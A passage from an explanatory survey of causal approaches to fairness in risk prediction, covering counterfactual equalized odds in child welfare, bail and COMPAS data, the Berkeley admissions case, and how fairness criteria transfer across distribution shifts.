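In simulations, the disagreement can be large. Mishler and colleagues imagine a school district where 40% of minority pupils would fail without a tutor, and 60% of those already have one. For the majority, the figures are 20% and 40%. A model that predicts recorded failure meets ordinary equalized odds, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. If tutoring always works, the paper's parameters imply that the model flags only 38% of the minority pupils who need a tutor, compared with 52% in the majority. This is because pupils who pass thanks to a tutor are recorded as passes, so the model rarely flags them, and they make up a larger share of the pupils in need in the minority. If the district then tutored only flagged pupils, the share of minority pupils in need who got a tutor would drop from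 60% to 38%, while the majority's share would rise from 40% to 52%.

Correcting a model on recorded outcomes can also do harm. Coston and colleagues simulated 100,000 people in two groups with the same baseline risk. A treatment that cut risk by 90% went to 71% of one group and 40% of the other. The initial model met counterfactual equalized odds for scores, meaning that people with the same $Y(0)$ had the same average score in both groups. Among people with a recorded bad outcome, average scores differed by 2 points between the groups. A standard correction removed that gap but opened gaps of 6 points among people with $Y(0)=1$ and 4 points among people with $Y(0)=0$. People in the less-treated group who needed help now had lower average scores than those in the other group, which added to the disadvantage they already had.

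For real data, Coston and colleagues used more than 30,000 calls to the child welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The decision was whether to investigate, and the outcome was another call about the child within six months. They trained one model on all recorded outcomes and another only on calls that workers had not investigated, so that the second would predict risk without an investigation. When they evaluated the models against recorded outcomes, the second model appeared to overestimate risk and to be poorly calibrated by race, because the county had investigated Black families more often and investigations reduced repeat calls. When they used the doubly robust estimates instead, the second model was well calibrated for both races, while the first underestimated risk for both.

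This result depends on the records containing nearly everything hotline workers considered. Coston and colleagues therefore also checked the models against later decisions by social workers. When each model flagged half of all calls, the first flagged only about half of the children whom the county later placed outside their homes, and the second flagged 73%. Social workers can be wrong or biased too, but this check does not depend on the estimated potential outcomes.

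Coston and colleagues compared calibration across races. They did not test a correction for equalized odds on these data because error rates and recorded base rates were already similar across races.

In the COMPAS data, changing the outcome made little difference to the results. Mishler and colleagues analysed 5,278 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, counting anyone who left jail within three days as released. They estimated that COMPAS would rate as high risk 43% of the Black defendants and 24% of the white defendants who would not reoffend if released. ProPublica had found a similar ratio using recorded outcomes. One possible reason is that a few extra days or weeks in jail have little effect on whether someone reoffends within two years. But the adjustment for detention used only race, sex, age, earlier crimes, the seriousness of the charge and the COMPAS rating. Judges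 see more information than that, and Mishler and colleagues decline to draw strong conclusions about COMPAS.

They also built a correction that changes some ratings at random, with probabilities chosen to keep the counterfactual gaps within a limit while adding as few errors as possible. With a limit of five points, it changed 9% of Black defendants' high-risk ratings to low and 23% of white defendants' low-risk ratings to high. The false positive rates became 39% and 42%, and the overall error rate rose from 36% to 39%. Most of the narrowing came from wrongly rating more white defendants as high risk. In the child welfare data, the method returned a rule that flagged every call once a missed case counted more than twice as much as a false alarm. That rule meets counterfactual equalized odds perfectly but doesn't help the agency choose cases.

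### Evidence from random assignment

A randomized trial removes the need to assume that the records explain who got which treatment. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, used data on 30,510 patients from GUSTO-I, a trial that randomly assigned people with heart attacks to different clot-dissolving drugs. The baseline was streptokinase, an older drug, so $Y(0)$ was whether a patient would die within 30 days on that drug. For each of six models that predict death, they searched for subgroups in which the predictions diverge from baseline outcomes.

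The models had similar accuracy overall, but all had subgroups with noticeable errors. One of the more detailed models underestimated deaths among 5,013 patients outside the US who had waited longer for treatment and had no earlier cardiovascular disease. Age, sex, blood pressure and signs of heart failure repeatedly defined the subgroups. Because the method searches for large errors, Neher and Wolfson treat the error sizes it finds as exploratory, although many of the patterns reappeared in held-out patients.

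Chance differences are a particular problem for small groups, such as Black women over 80. *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson, 2022) extends the counterfactual measures to such intersecting groups and compares the gaps with those of a hypothetical fair model. The clinical software toolkit *FairLogue* (2026) includes such a procedure, which randomly shuffles the group labels to show what gaps chance could produce.

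A trial can also randomise whether a decision-maker sees a prediction. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers gave judges a risk score and recommendation for a random half of bail hearings. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 of these cases, with release without cash bail as the baseline. A false positive is a defendant who has to post cash bail but would not have committed misconduct without it. Nobody can observe which defendants these are, but the design still shows whether the score changes how many there are.

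Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 defendants, and that without the score judges release 620 people who stay out of trouble, while with it they release 640. Randomisation makes the total number who would stay out of trouble if released about equal in both halves. If that total is 800, judges wrongly demand bail from 180 people without the score and 160 with it. If it is 750, the numbers are 130 and 110. The difference is 20 either way. But the total is unknown, so the trial alone can't give each race's false positive rate, and an analyst can't fully check counterfactual equalized odds without further assumptions.

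Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the score did not significantly change judges' errors, overall or among white or non-white defendants. Judges demanded cash bail in about 25% of cases with or without the score, whereas the tool recommended it in 36%. The data give only a range of possible error rates for the tool alone, because judges often decided differently from its recommendation. But the range was narrow enough to show that following the tool would have produced more false positives. The researchers used these interim data to illustrate their method.

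Courts also produce something close to random assignment when cases go to whichever judge is available. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) uses this feature of New York City's bail courts. Judges who see comparable defendants release different shares of them. The paper extends the trend from strict to lenient judges to estimate how common $Y(0)=1$ would be in each race if a judge released everyone. This avoids the assumption that the records contain everything judges know, but it requires the trend to continue beyond the release rates of actual judges.

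Arnold and colleagues found that an algorithm recommended release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, which violates counterfactual equalized odds. This gap accounted for 77% of the total racial difference in the algorithm's recommendations. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) later used the same source of variation to build algorithms that did not have this disparity and predicted misconduct more accurately.

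### Which changes the criteria survive

The invariance proof holds the features and the baseline risk fixed. The table shows what happens to a fixed model when different things change.

| Change | Counterfactual equalized odds | Counterfactual predictive parity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment rates, or how well the treatment works | Survives | Survives |
| Group sizes only | Survives | Survives |
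| How common $Y(0)=1$ is, with $P(X \mid Y(0), A)$ fixed | Survives | Survives only if the odds of $Y(0)=1$ change by the same factor in every group |
| Features, with $P(Y(0) \mid X, A)$ fixed | Can fail | Survives if the score equals the baseline risk; can fail for coarser scores and decisions |
| What happens to people under the baseline decision | Can fail | Can fail |
| Effects of one person's treatment on another's $Y(0)$ | Can fail | Can fail |

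The rows on group sizes, prevalence and features give the same rules as for ordinary criteria, with $Y(0)$ in place of $Y$. Counterfactual equalized odds can therefore stop holding when a hospital starts serving older patients, even if its treatment decisions stay the same.

Decisions can also change the features. The Allegheny County records include families' child welfare history, so an investigation today can alter the features a model uses for the next call about the same family. If the county investigates one group more often, that group's features shift, and the criteria are no longer protected from changes in decisions.

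A change in the baseline is harder to notice because the name of the decision may stay the same. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 defendants, of whom 200 would miss court if released. In each group, a model flags 120 of those 200 and 160 of the other 800, so it meets both criteria. The county then starts a free bus to the courthouse from the district where group $b$ lives, and 60 of the flagged people who would have missed court now attend. In group $b$, the true positive rate falls from 60% to 43%, and the positive predictive value falls from 43% to 21%. Neither changes in group $a$, so the model no longer meets either criterion.

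The county could keep the old baseline and define $Y(0)$ as the outcome after release without a bus. Both criteria would then survive, but they would describe a situation that no longer exists and that new records contain no information about. The same choice arises when a new drug replaces streptokinase as usual care. Even a baseline that seems simple can depend on other institutions. In Dane County, some defendants whom the judge releases without cash bail stay in jail because immigration or other authorities ask for them to be held. If those requests became more common, $Y(0)$ would change even if the judges' decisions stayed the same.

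The proof also fails when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. Vaccinating some people lowers the risk of infection for their unvaccinated neighbours, so $Y(0)$ depends on how many others get the vaccine. If a programme reaches mostly one group's neighbourhoods, raising the treatment rate changes that group's baseline risk. Coston and colleagues consider such effects unlikely between separate families, and gave all children in a family the same treatment status. Ben-Michael and colleagues limited their analysis to first arrests, partly because a judge who has seen the score in one case might decide a later case differently.

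If almost everyone in a group is treated, the criteria may still hold, but nobody can check them reliably. Suppose 99% of a group of 1,000 people get the treatment. Their baseline risk must then be estimated from the other 10, and if that risk is 30%, the margin of error is about 28 percentage points either way. Mishler and colleagues dropped about 20% of the child welfare calls because workers were almost certain to investigate them. This is reasonable for a tool meant to help with uncertain cases, and leaving those calls in made little difference to the results. But a fairness result for the remaining calls does not cover the families the county almost always investigates.

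A model can create this problem if staff follow it closely. Once a hospital gives extra care to every flagged patient, it gets no new data on how flagged patients do under usual care. It can rely on old records while the baseline stays the same. After that, it would need to leave some flagged patients on usual care, which is easiest to justify when there isn't enough extra care for everyone and a lottery decides who gets it.

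## Identical statistics from different causal structures

Checking ordinary equalized odds requires no causal assumptions, unlike checking the counterfactual version. But different causal structures can produce the same records, and the structure affects both whether a model seems fair and how long it will keep meeting a criterion.

### Two lending scenarios with the same statistics

Hardt and colleagues demonstrate the problem with two scenarios. In both, $Y=1$ means that an applicant repays a loan, $Y=-1$ means that they don't, and the two equally large groups are $A=1$ and $A=-1$. One of them, which we can call the record scenario, has the graph

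$$A \to X_1, \quad A \to Y, \quad Y \to X_2.$$

Here $X_1$ might be the language an applicant speaks at home, which reveals their group but has no other connection with repayment. $X_2$ might be their financial activity, which depends on the group only through $Y$. A score based on $X_2$ alone seems fair, and it meets equalized odds because conditioning on $Y$ blocks the path from $A$ to $X_2$. A lender could predict repayment more accurately by also using the group, but this looks like profiling, since applicants with the same financial record would get different scores.

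The wealth scenario has the graph $A \to X_3 \to Y$. Wealth ($X_3$) differs between the groups, but equally wealthy people are equally likely to repay, whatever their group. A score based on wealth alone doesn't seem directly discriminatory. It meets sufficiency but not equalized odds. To meet equalized odds, the lender would have to lower the scores of the richer group and raise those of the poorer group, which Hardt and colleagues call "corrective discrimination".

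They then choose numbers that make the scenarios match. In the record scenario, 88% of group 1 and 12% of group −1 repay, so the odds of repayment in group $a$ are $e^{2a}$. $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus normally distributed noise with variance 1, and observing $X_2=x_2$ multiplies the odds by $e^{2x_2}$. The odds of repayment are therefore

$$e^{2a} \times e^{2x_2} = e^{2(a+x_2)}.$$

The most accurate score is $R^* = A + X_2$, and the best score that meets equalized odds is $\tilde R = X_2$.

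In the wealth scenario, $X_3$ has the same distribution within each group that $A+X_2$ has in the record scenario, and the odds of repayment are $e^{2x_3}$. The most accurate score is $R^* = X_3$, and the best equalized-odds score is $\tilde R = X_3 - A$. The two scenarios therefore have the same group sizes, the same distribution of $R^*$ within each group, and the same odds of repayment at each value of $R^*$, which together determine the joint distribution of $A$, $Y$ and $R^*$. Since $\tilde R = R^* - A$ in both scenarios, every statistic calculated from the groups, outcomes and scores is also the same in both.

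In both scenarios, an applicant from group 1 with $R^* = 1.5$ has a 95% chance of repaying, and an applicant from group −1 with $R^* = -0.5$ has a 27% chance. In the record scenario, the two have the same financial record and get different scores only because of their group. In the wealth scenario, one is richer than the other. An auditor who saw only groups, scores and outcomes would have to reach the same verdict in both scenarios.

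Even an auditor who saw the features couldn't tell which structure produced them without knowing what they mean or how they arose, because a dataset in which $X_1 = A$ and $X_3 = X_1 + X_2$ fits both structures. Hardt and colleagues conclude that statistical criteria can identify concerns for further investigation but can't prove that a model is fair or unfair.

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) formalize the difference between the scenarios. They call a variable "resolving" if the sensitive attribute influences it in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. A model shows unresolved discrimination if the attribute affects its output along a causal path that does not pass through a resolving variable. If people accept wealth as resolving, $R^*$ shows no unresolved discrimination in the wealth scenario. It does show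 unresolved discrimination in the record scenario, because the group enters the score directly. Kilbertus and colleagues use the two scenarios to prove that no statistical criterion can, in general, detect unresolved discrimination, even when everyone agrees on which variables are resolving.

### The Berkeley admissions case

In autumn 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied for graduate study at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women, which violates demographic parity. But within departments, admission rates did not differ significantly between the sexes. Women had applied more often than men to departments that were hard to get into. Bickel and colleagues, who published this analysis in 1975, found no pattern of discrimination by the admissions committees.

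Kilbertus and colleagues represent the case with the arrows $A \to X \to R$ and $A \to R$, where $A$ is sex, $X$ is the choice of department and $R$ is the admission decision. If department choice is a resolving variable, only the direct arrow from sex to admission is a problem. Treating it as a resolving variable is a value judgement. Someone who thinks some departments discourage women from applying might reject it, and the admission figures can't settle the disagreement.

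The figures may not show whether the direct arrow exists either. The statistician William Kruskal objected to Bickel's analysis that a hidden factor might influence both department choice and admission. Suppose a department admits 45% of its male applicants and 45% of its female applicants. In one possible case, half of the applicants of each sex are strong, and the committee admits 60% of strong applicants and 30% of weak ones, ignoring sex. In another, half of the men are still strong and the committee admits men at those same rates, but it admits only 50% of strong women and 20% of weak women. If weaker women tend to avoid the department, so that five in six of the women who apply are strong, it will still admit 45% of women, even though each woman has a lower chance than an equally strong man.

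Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, test what the data can show if such hidden factors exist. They assume that no hidden factor links sex to department choice or admission, and that the sample is not distorted by selection. Suppose sex has no direct effect on admission, and let $q$ be the share of all applicants whom a given department would admit if they applied there. This share is then the same for men and women. The share of men who apply there and get in can't exceed $q$, and the share of women who apply there and get rejected can't exceed $1-q$. These two shares therefore can't add up to more than 1, and the same is true with the sexes swapped. In symbols,

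$$\sum_r \max_a P(X=x, R=r \mid A=a) \le 1 \quad \text{for every department } x.$$

This inequality is a case of the instrumental-variable inequalities, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1995. If the data violated it, sex would have a direct effect or at least one of the assumptions would be false.

Bhadane and colleagues applied the test to the six largest departments. They drew a million sets of probabilities consistent with the data, and none violated the inequality. They conclude that fairness is "undecidable" here, because the data can be explained both by models in which sex directly affects admission and by models in which it doesn't. Bickel's more reassuring conclusion depends on the assumption that department choice and admission have no hidden common cause.

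The test also had little power to find discrimination because applicants were spread over six departments, so a pass is weak evidence about how the committees behaved. If 30% of men and 30% of women apply to a department that admits every man and rejects every woman, the two shares add up to only 0.6, and the department passes.

Even without hidden factors, equal admission rates within departments don't prove that sex has no effect. Bhadane and colleagues give an example that amounts to a committee tossing a coin for each applicant and reversing the result for women. Half of each sex gets in, but every woman would have received the opposite decision had she been a man.

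### The argument for causal models

These cases lead to a general argument:

1. A statistical criterion depends only on the joint distribution of group, features, outcome and output.
2. Different causal structures can produce the same joint distribution.
3. Those structures can respond differently to the same change.
4. So the joint distribution alone cannot show whether a criterion will last.
5. Causal structure supplies what is missing, because a change to one mechanism leaves the others as they were.

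The opening premise is true by definition. The lending scenarios prove that different structures can share a distribution, and they show how those structures can respond differently to a change. Suppose group −1's repayment rate rises from 12% to 88%, matching group 1's. In the record scenario, repayment is related to financial records as before, so the score $X_2$ still meets equalized odds. $R^*$ no longer meets sufficiency, because at a score of 0, 50% of group 1 but 98% of group −1 now repay.

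In the wealth scenario, group −1 catches up by becoming as wealthy as group 1. Wealth still predicts repayment equally well in both groups, so $R^*$ still meets sufficiency. But $\tilde R$ still corrects for a disadvantage that group −1 no longer has. Among people with the same outcome, that group now scores two points higher on average, so equalized odds fails.

| After group −1 catches up | Equalized odds for $\tilde R$ | Sufficiency for $R^*$ |
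| --- | --- | --- |
| Record scenario | Survives | Fails |
| Wealth scenario | Fails | Survives |

As in the earlier example of a falling base rate, the statistics before the change and the size of the change aren't enough to predict which criterion will survive.

The final premise is an assumption about the world called the principle of independent mechanisms. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) states it as the claim that the data-generating process consists of autonomous modules that "do not inform or influence each other". *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) treats informing and influencing separately. Mechanisms don't inform each other if knowing one gives no information about the others. Forecasts about fairness criteria need only the claim that mechanisms don't influence each other, which Singh and colleagues call the invariance of mechanisms.

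The principle applies to the causal direction. If $X$ causes $Y$, then $P(X)$ and $P(Y \mid X)$ can change separately, but *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) notes that this need not be true of $P(Y)$ and $P(X \mid Y)$. *Directed Acyclic Graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling* (2020) applies this to medicine. If smoking causes a disease, a change in how many people smoke should produce only a covariate shift. If a disease causes a fever, a change in how common the disease is should produce only a prevalence shift.

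*Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (2021) describes the principle as informal, though researchers have proposed formal versions. The principle also doesn't imply that only one mechanism will change at a time. Schrouff and colleagues found that every part of their causal graph differed between skin patients in the US and Colombia. A forecast therefore needs both a causal graph and a judgement about which mechanisms will change.

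### Fairness today and fairness later

Kilbertus and colleagues use causal structure to assess whether a model is fair today. Causal structure matters here even if the data never shift, because structures with the same statistics can differ in fairness. This assessment also requires deciding which influences of the sensitive attribute are acceptable.

Forecasting whether a criterion will continue to hold requires the principle of independent mechanisms, but no such value judgement. Suppose a campaign persuades weaker women to apply as readily as weaker men to the department that admits 45% of applicants of each sex, so that half of the female applicants are now strong. If the committee ignores sex and half of the female applicants were already strong, nothing changes. If it holds women to a higher standard, their admission rate falls to 35%, and a ten-point gap opens although the committee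 behaves as before. This forecast doesn't depend on whether department choice is a resolving variable, so someone who rejects causal definitions of fairness could still use causal graphs to make it.

### Can data alone identify the structure?

The lending scenarios depend on exact cancellations, which researchers often rule out by assuming faithfulness: variables are independent only when the graph requires it, never because two effects happen to cancel. The record scenario, for example, violates this assumption because group and repayment are independent given $R^*$ even though group directly affects repayment. If faithfulness held, researchers could use data to tell the two scenarios apart, because their graphs imply different independences.

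Kilbertus and colleagues reply that such violations arise naturally when people design predictors. A developer who trains a score for accuracy tries to make it contain everything the group reveals about the outcome. A developer who corrects a score for equalized odds deliberately makes the effects of group and features cancel. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, likewise consider exact cancellation unusual unless someone constructs variables to produce it.

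Faithfulness also rarely narrows the options to a single graph, since, as Baer and colleagues note, a distribution usually fits several graphs with arrows in different directions. For example, if the group affects both a feature $X$ and the outcome $Y$, the graphs with $X \to Y$ and $Y \to X$ both imply no independences, so independence tests cannot distinguish them.

Baer and colleagues also doubt that scenarios like the record scenario are common, because most predictions concern the future, and features that come before the outcome can't be its effects. This is a good objection to using that scenario as a model of lending, where the application precedes repayment. It has less force in diagnosis, where a disease causes the symptoms that a model uses. Knowing the order of events also doesn't fully determine the causal structure. A low credit score might cause default by raising the interest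 rate a borrower pays, or an unstable income might cause both the low score and the default. The credit score comes first either way, but a cap on interest rates would reduce defaults only if high rates help cause them.

A stronger objection is that several datasets can supply the missing knowledge without any causal language. The argument shows only that one joint distribution isn't enough. A lender with data from before and after group −1 caught up could check which had stayed the same, the relationship between repayment and financial records or the one between wealth and repayment. A company with records from 20 cities could look for criteria that held in all of them.

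This limits the argument, so an organisation with varied data may not need a causal graph. But those data show only the effects of the kinds of change they contain. To expect the same pattern in a 21st city, the company must also assume that this city differs from the others in ways it has already seen.

With a causal graph, an analyst can also combine evidence from different datasets. Suppose one pair of hospitals differs only in its cameras and another only in how common a disease is. Using the graph and the principle of independent mechanisms, the analyst can predict what will happen at a hospital that differs in both ways, even if no such hospital is in the data. The accuracy of this prediction depends on whether the graph is correct and the principle holds.

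### Do mechanisms change separately in social settings?

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that the assumption of separate mechanisms, which they call modularity, fails for social categories. The Berkeley graph contains one mechanism by which sex influences department choice and another by which sex and department influence admission. Under modularity, either mechanism could change without affecting the other. They argue that many supposed effects of sex are instead part of what sex is as a social status. If so, there is no separate attribute "sex" that could stay the same while everything associated with it changed. They propose diagramming what constitutes a social group instead of what it causes.

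Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, reply that a category and its constituents belong in separate causal models at different levels of detail. Their analogy is a bird that pecks at anything red. Nobody can make an object red without making it crimson, scarlet or some other shade, but redness can still cause the pecking. Similarly, race can summarize more specific attributes, such as appearance, ancestry and social position, and changing race means changing some of those attributes.

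This works only if different ways of changing the category have about the same effect, as different shades of red do for the bird. If changing the name on a job application affected employers differently from changing the applicant's neighbourhood, there might be no single effect of race to measure. Mossé and colleagues accept that someone must still decide which attributes make up a category and which comparisons matter. Their reply makes causal claims about race coherent, but these choices leave much of the disagreement about fairness unresolved.

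Another response is to avoid assuming modularity. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) uses backtracking counterfactuals, which keep the causal laws fixed and describe how earlier conditions would have had to differ for a person to belong to another group.

The conceptual objection matters most for judging whether a model is fair today, since many causal definitions of discrimination depend on what would happen if a person's race or sex were different. Forecasts don't require that comparison; one about Berkeley requires only that committees keep deciding in the same way when women's choices of department change.

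That may be false. If many more women applied to physics, physicists might come to see female applicants differently. If a poor group became wealthier, banks might offer it better terms, which would change the chance of repayment at a given level of wealth. An analyst can add such reactions to the graph as arrows, but each one leaves fewer mechanisms fixed, and so fewer criteria that the analyst can use the graph to show will last.

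## Using a causal graph to find criteria that transfer

If a causal graph shows which mechanisms differ between source and target, an analyst can use it to work out before deployment which fairness criteria a model will still meet. Sometimes the analyst can also choose the model's features so that more of the criteria hold in the target.

### Conditions for transfer

Let $V$ be the features that a model uses, which may include the group $A$. The model calculates its output $R$ from $V$ alone. So if $V$ has the same distribution at both sites among some set of people, $R$ does too. Singh and colleagues use this to state conditions that an analyst can check by d-separation:

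| What stays the same at both sites | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Each group's acceptance rate, so demographic parity transfers | $V \perp S \mid A$ |
| Each group's true and false positive rates, so equalized odds transfers | $V \perp S \mid Y, A$ |
| The outcome rule $P(Y \mid V)$ | $Y \perp S \mid V$ |

The outcome rule is the relation between the features $V$ and the outcome $Y$. If it is the same at both sites, a model that fits it well in the source also fits it well in the target. If $V$ includes the group, a score equal to $P(Y=1 \mid V)$ stays calibrated in every group.

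The two fairness conditions are stricter than necessary because they keep each group's rates fixed, while the criteria only require the rates to stay equal across groups. The conditions also preserve any gap the model already has in the source.

What the conditions imply depends on the direction of the arrows. In one graph, the features cause the outcome, as when blood pressure affects the risk of heart disease:

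$$A \to X, \quad A \to Y, \quad X \to Y.$$

In the other, the outcome causes the features, as when a disease produces symptoms:

$$A \to Y, \quad A \to X, \quad Y \to X.$$

For a model that uses both $X$ and $A$, d-separation gives these results:

| Graph | Arrow from $S$ | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Outcome rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Features cause outcome | $S \to X$ | Can fail | Can fail | Transfers |
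| Features cause outcome | $S \to Y$ | Transfers | Can fail | Can fail |
| Outcome causes features | $S \to X$ | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| Outcome causes features | $S \to Y$ | Can fail | Transfers | Can fail |

If the graph has an arrow $S \to Y$ and the features cause the outcome, the path from $S$ to $X$ is $S \to Y \leftarrow X$. The collision at $Y$ blocks this path, so acceptance rates stay the same, but equalized odds compares people with the same outcome, which opens the path. If the outcome causes the features instead, the path is the chain $S \to Y \to X$, and conditioning on $Y$ blocks it. An arrow $S \to A$ alone breaks none of the criteria in either graph, because the model uses $A$ and every condition then holds it fixed.

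These rules restate the earlier ones for single shifts in terms of the graph. The graph is more useful when a model has several features and only some of them shift. If the shifted feature is a symptom, the analyst can often drop it. The disease and the other symptoms don't depend on it, so all three conditions hold for the remaining features.

Dropping a cause whose distribution has shifted doesn't work. Suppose that among 60-year-olds, the risk of a disease is 20% for smokers and 5% for non-smokers. If 30% of them smoke where the model was trained, their average risk there is 9.5%. If only 10% smoke at the new site, it is 6.5%. A model that uses age but not smoking will therefore overstate the risk at the new site. If smoking is less common there in only one group, the model will overstate the risk for that group alone.

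### Choosing features with the graph

Singh and colleagues turned the conditions into an algorithm for a developer who has a graph and source data but no data from the target:

1. Train a model on every possible subset of the features, without a fairness constraint, and rank the subsets by their error on held-out source data.
2. Go down the ranking to the first subset that meets both the outcome rule and the condition for the chosen fairness criterion.
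3. Train the final model on that subset, with the fairness constraint, using the source data.

Even twenty features have about a million subsets, so Singh and colleagues suggest first removing features that predict little. In the flu graph, any subset with temperature fails, because conditioning on temperature opens the path $S \to T \leftarrow Y$. Age group and exposure together meet both conditions.

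Singh and colleagues prove that, for demographic parity and equal opportunity, the resulting model has the lowest worst-case error of any fair model across all targets that meet the conditions. In the worst target, the dropped features are noise, so using them would not improve predictions. Because the guarantee covers shifts of any size, the method drops features that would still be useful when the real shift is small. A developer who has the target's features but not its outcomes can do better by reweighting the source data to match those features.

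If $V$ includes the group, as it does in both of the paper's main examples, the two conditions together constrain each group in two ways. People with the same outcome must have the same distribution of features at both sites, and people with the same features must have the same probability of the outcome at both sites. By Bayes' rule, this is possible only if the group's base rate is also the same at both sites. The algorithm therefore drops features until the sites differ only in the sizes of the groups, which is the only kind of shift that every criterion survives.

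Singh and colleagues simulated the flu example with 50 pairs of source and target datasets, each with 2,000 people. The target data had noisier temperature readings and a different mix of ages. In the strongest shift, one age group grew from about half of the population to 94%.

As the shift grew, a model with all the features lost accuracy. A model that used only age and exposure stayed accurate, but it violated equalized odds more than the model with all the features did. This is probably because, without temperature, the model relied more on age, so it more often gave different predictions to adults and children with the same flu status. When Singh and colleagues added an equalized-odds constraint in training, the violation became small with little loss of accuracy. Under a weak shift, leaving out temperature discarded useful information.

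Singh and colleagues also tested the method on 24,852 intensive-care hospital stays, predicting acute kidney injury a day before it began. About 21% of patients developed it. The sensitive attribute was sex. They split the stays at random into a source and a target, then created two shifts by removing half of the women from the source and deleting blood urea test results from half of the target records. According to their graph, a model without the urea test would meet both conditions.

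The table shows the results in the target. The violation is the largest difference between one sex's rate and the overall rate among patients with the same outcome. The area under the precision-recall curve measures how well a model finds cases without raising false alarms, and random guessing would score about 0.21.

| Model | Violation of equalized odds | Precision-recall area |
| --- | --- | --- |
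| All features | 0.040 | 0.626 |
| All features, fairness constraint | 0.019 | 0.620 |
| No urea test | 0.037 | 0.651 |
| No urea test, fairness constraint | 0.019 | 0.645 |

For the models without the urea test, the constraint cut the violation by 47% and the area under the precision-recall curve by only 0.8%. But the violation was just as low when the constrained model used all the features. Choosing features with the graph made the model more accurate but did not make it fairer.

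The artificial shifts probably explain this. Singh and colleagues deleted test results at random, which should have affected women and men about equally. They also changed the share of women, which doesn't change the error rates within each sex. A better test of fairness would use a shift that affects one group more, such as a hospital ordering the urea test less often for women. Singh and colleagues note that they filled in the missing results with the average value, so the experiment partly tests that choice. They planned to repeat it with data from several hospitals or periods.

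### When no feature set qualifies

The algorithm finds no solution if $S$ has an arrow into the outcome, because then no choice of features keeps the outcome rule fixed. It also generally fails when a direct cause of the outcome shifts, unless that cause is the sensitive attribute.

Singh and colleagues prove that some of these cases cannot be solved by any method that uses only source data. In their example, a feature $X$ that affects the outcome averages 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1. A score of $X - A$ has the same average in both groups, which is a form of demographic parity. In the target, the average of $X$ in group 1 rises by an unknown amount $\gamma$, and so does that group's average score. The source data contain no information about $\gamma$, so nobody can correct for it in advance.

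In other cases, the algorithm returns nothing even though a fairness criterion would transfer. If a disease becomes more common in one group and symptoms stay the same among the ill and the healthy, the outcome rule fails, but Asiaee and Aryan proved that equalized odds survives this shift. A hospital that cares mainly about equal error rates could check the fairness condition alone and accept that its risk scores will need recalibrating. Similarly, when the features cause the outcome and only the outcome's mechanism changes, demographic parity transfers although the outcome rule does not.

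If even the fairness condition fails, the developer can switch to another criterion that would serve the same purpose, if there is one, or collect data from the target. Checking the condition for demographic parity requires only the features and group memberships of people in the target, but checking it for the other criteria also requires their outcomes. Singh and colleagues also mention using the most accurate feature set anyway, but this comes with no guarantee.

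This problem is likely to be common in medicine. Schrouff and colleagues found that every part of their graph differed between the US and Colombian skin data, so no set of features would have qualified. Singh and colleagues advise leaving an arrow out of a graph only when there is good evidence that it is absent. This makes the algorithm more likely to return nothing, but wrongly omitting an arrow can produce a false guarantee.

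### Equalized odds as protection for accuracy

When the outcome rule fails, a model's accuracy may change even if its fairness doesn't. *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) shows that equalized odds can sometimes keep accuracy stable as well. Anti-causal prediction means predicting a cause from its effects, such as pneumonia from a chest X-ray.

In Makar and D'Amour's graph, pneumonia and sex both affect the X-ray. The two are correlated, but neither causes the other. Makar and D'Amour consider every target in which this correlation is different but the overall share of patients with pneumonia is the same, and X-rays look the same for each combination of sex and disease. They call a model risk-invariant if its average error is the same in all these targets.

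If a model misses 10% of ill women and 40% of ill men, it misses 13% of all cases when women make up 90% of the ill, and 37% when they make up 10%. A model that misses 20% of each group misses 20% of all cases whatever the proportion of women. The general proof uses the same reasoning. A model's average error is a weighted average of its errors on ill women, ill men, healthy women and healthy men, and the targets differ only in how they split the ill and the healthy by sex. If the model's scores meet equalized odds, both sexes have the same average error at a given disease status, so the split doesn't affect the model's average error.

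Makar and D'Amour also prove that the most accurate risk-invariant model meets equalized odds, under the further assumption that the model can extract a part of the image that sex does not affect and that carries all the information about pneumonia. They note that some conditions would violate this assumption. Heart disease, for example, looks very different on the electrocardiograms of children and adults.

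In these results, fairness does not always reduce accuracy. The most accurate model in the source generally violates equalized odds because it also uses signs of the patient's sex. But if a hospital wants the most accurate model whose accuracy will stay the same as the correlation changes, requiring equalized odds does not reduce accuracy. Requiring demographic parity does, because the best risk-invariant model violates it whenever pneumonia rates differ between the sexes. The direction of causation matters here too, since Makar and D'Amour cite a proof by Veitch and colleagues that demographic parity can be compatible with a related kind of robustness when the features cause the outcome.

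They tested the theory on 21,232 chest X-rays. In the training data, 90% of the patients with pneumonia were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. In six test sets, these shares ranged from 10% to 95%. An ordinary neural network did best on data with the same shares as the training data, but its performance fell quickly as the correlation between sex and pneumonia weakened and then reversed. A network with a penalty for violating demographic parity learned to use sex in the opposite direction.

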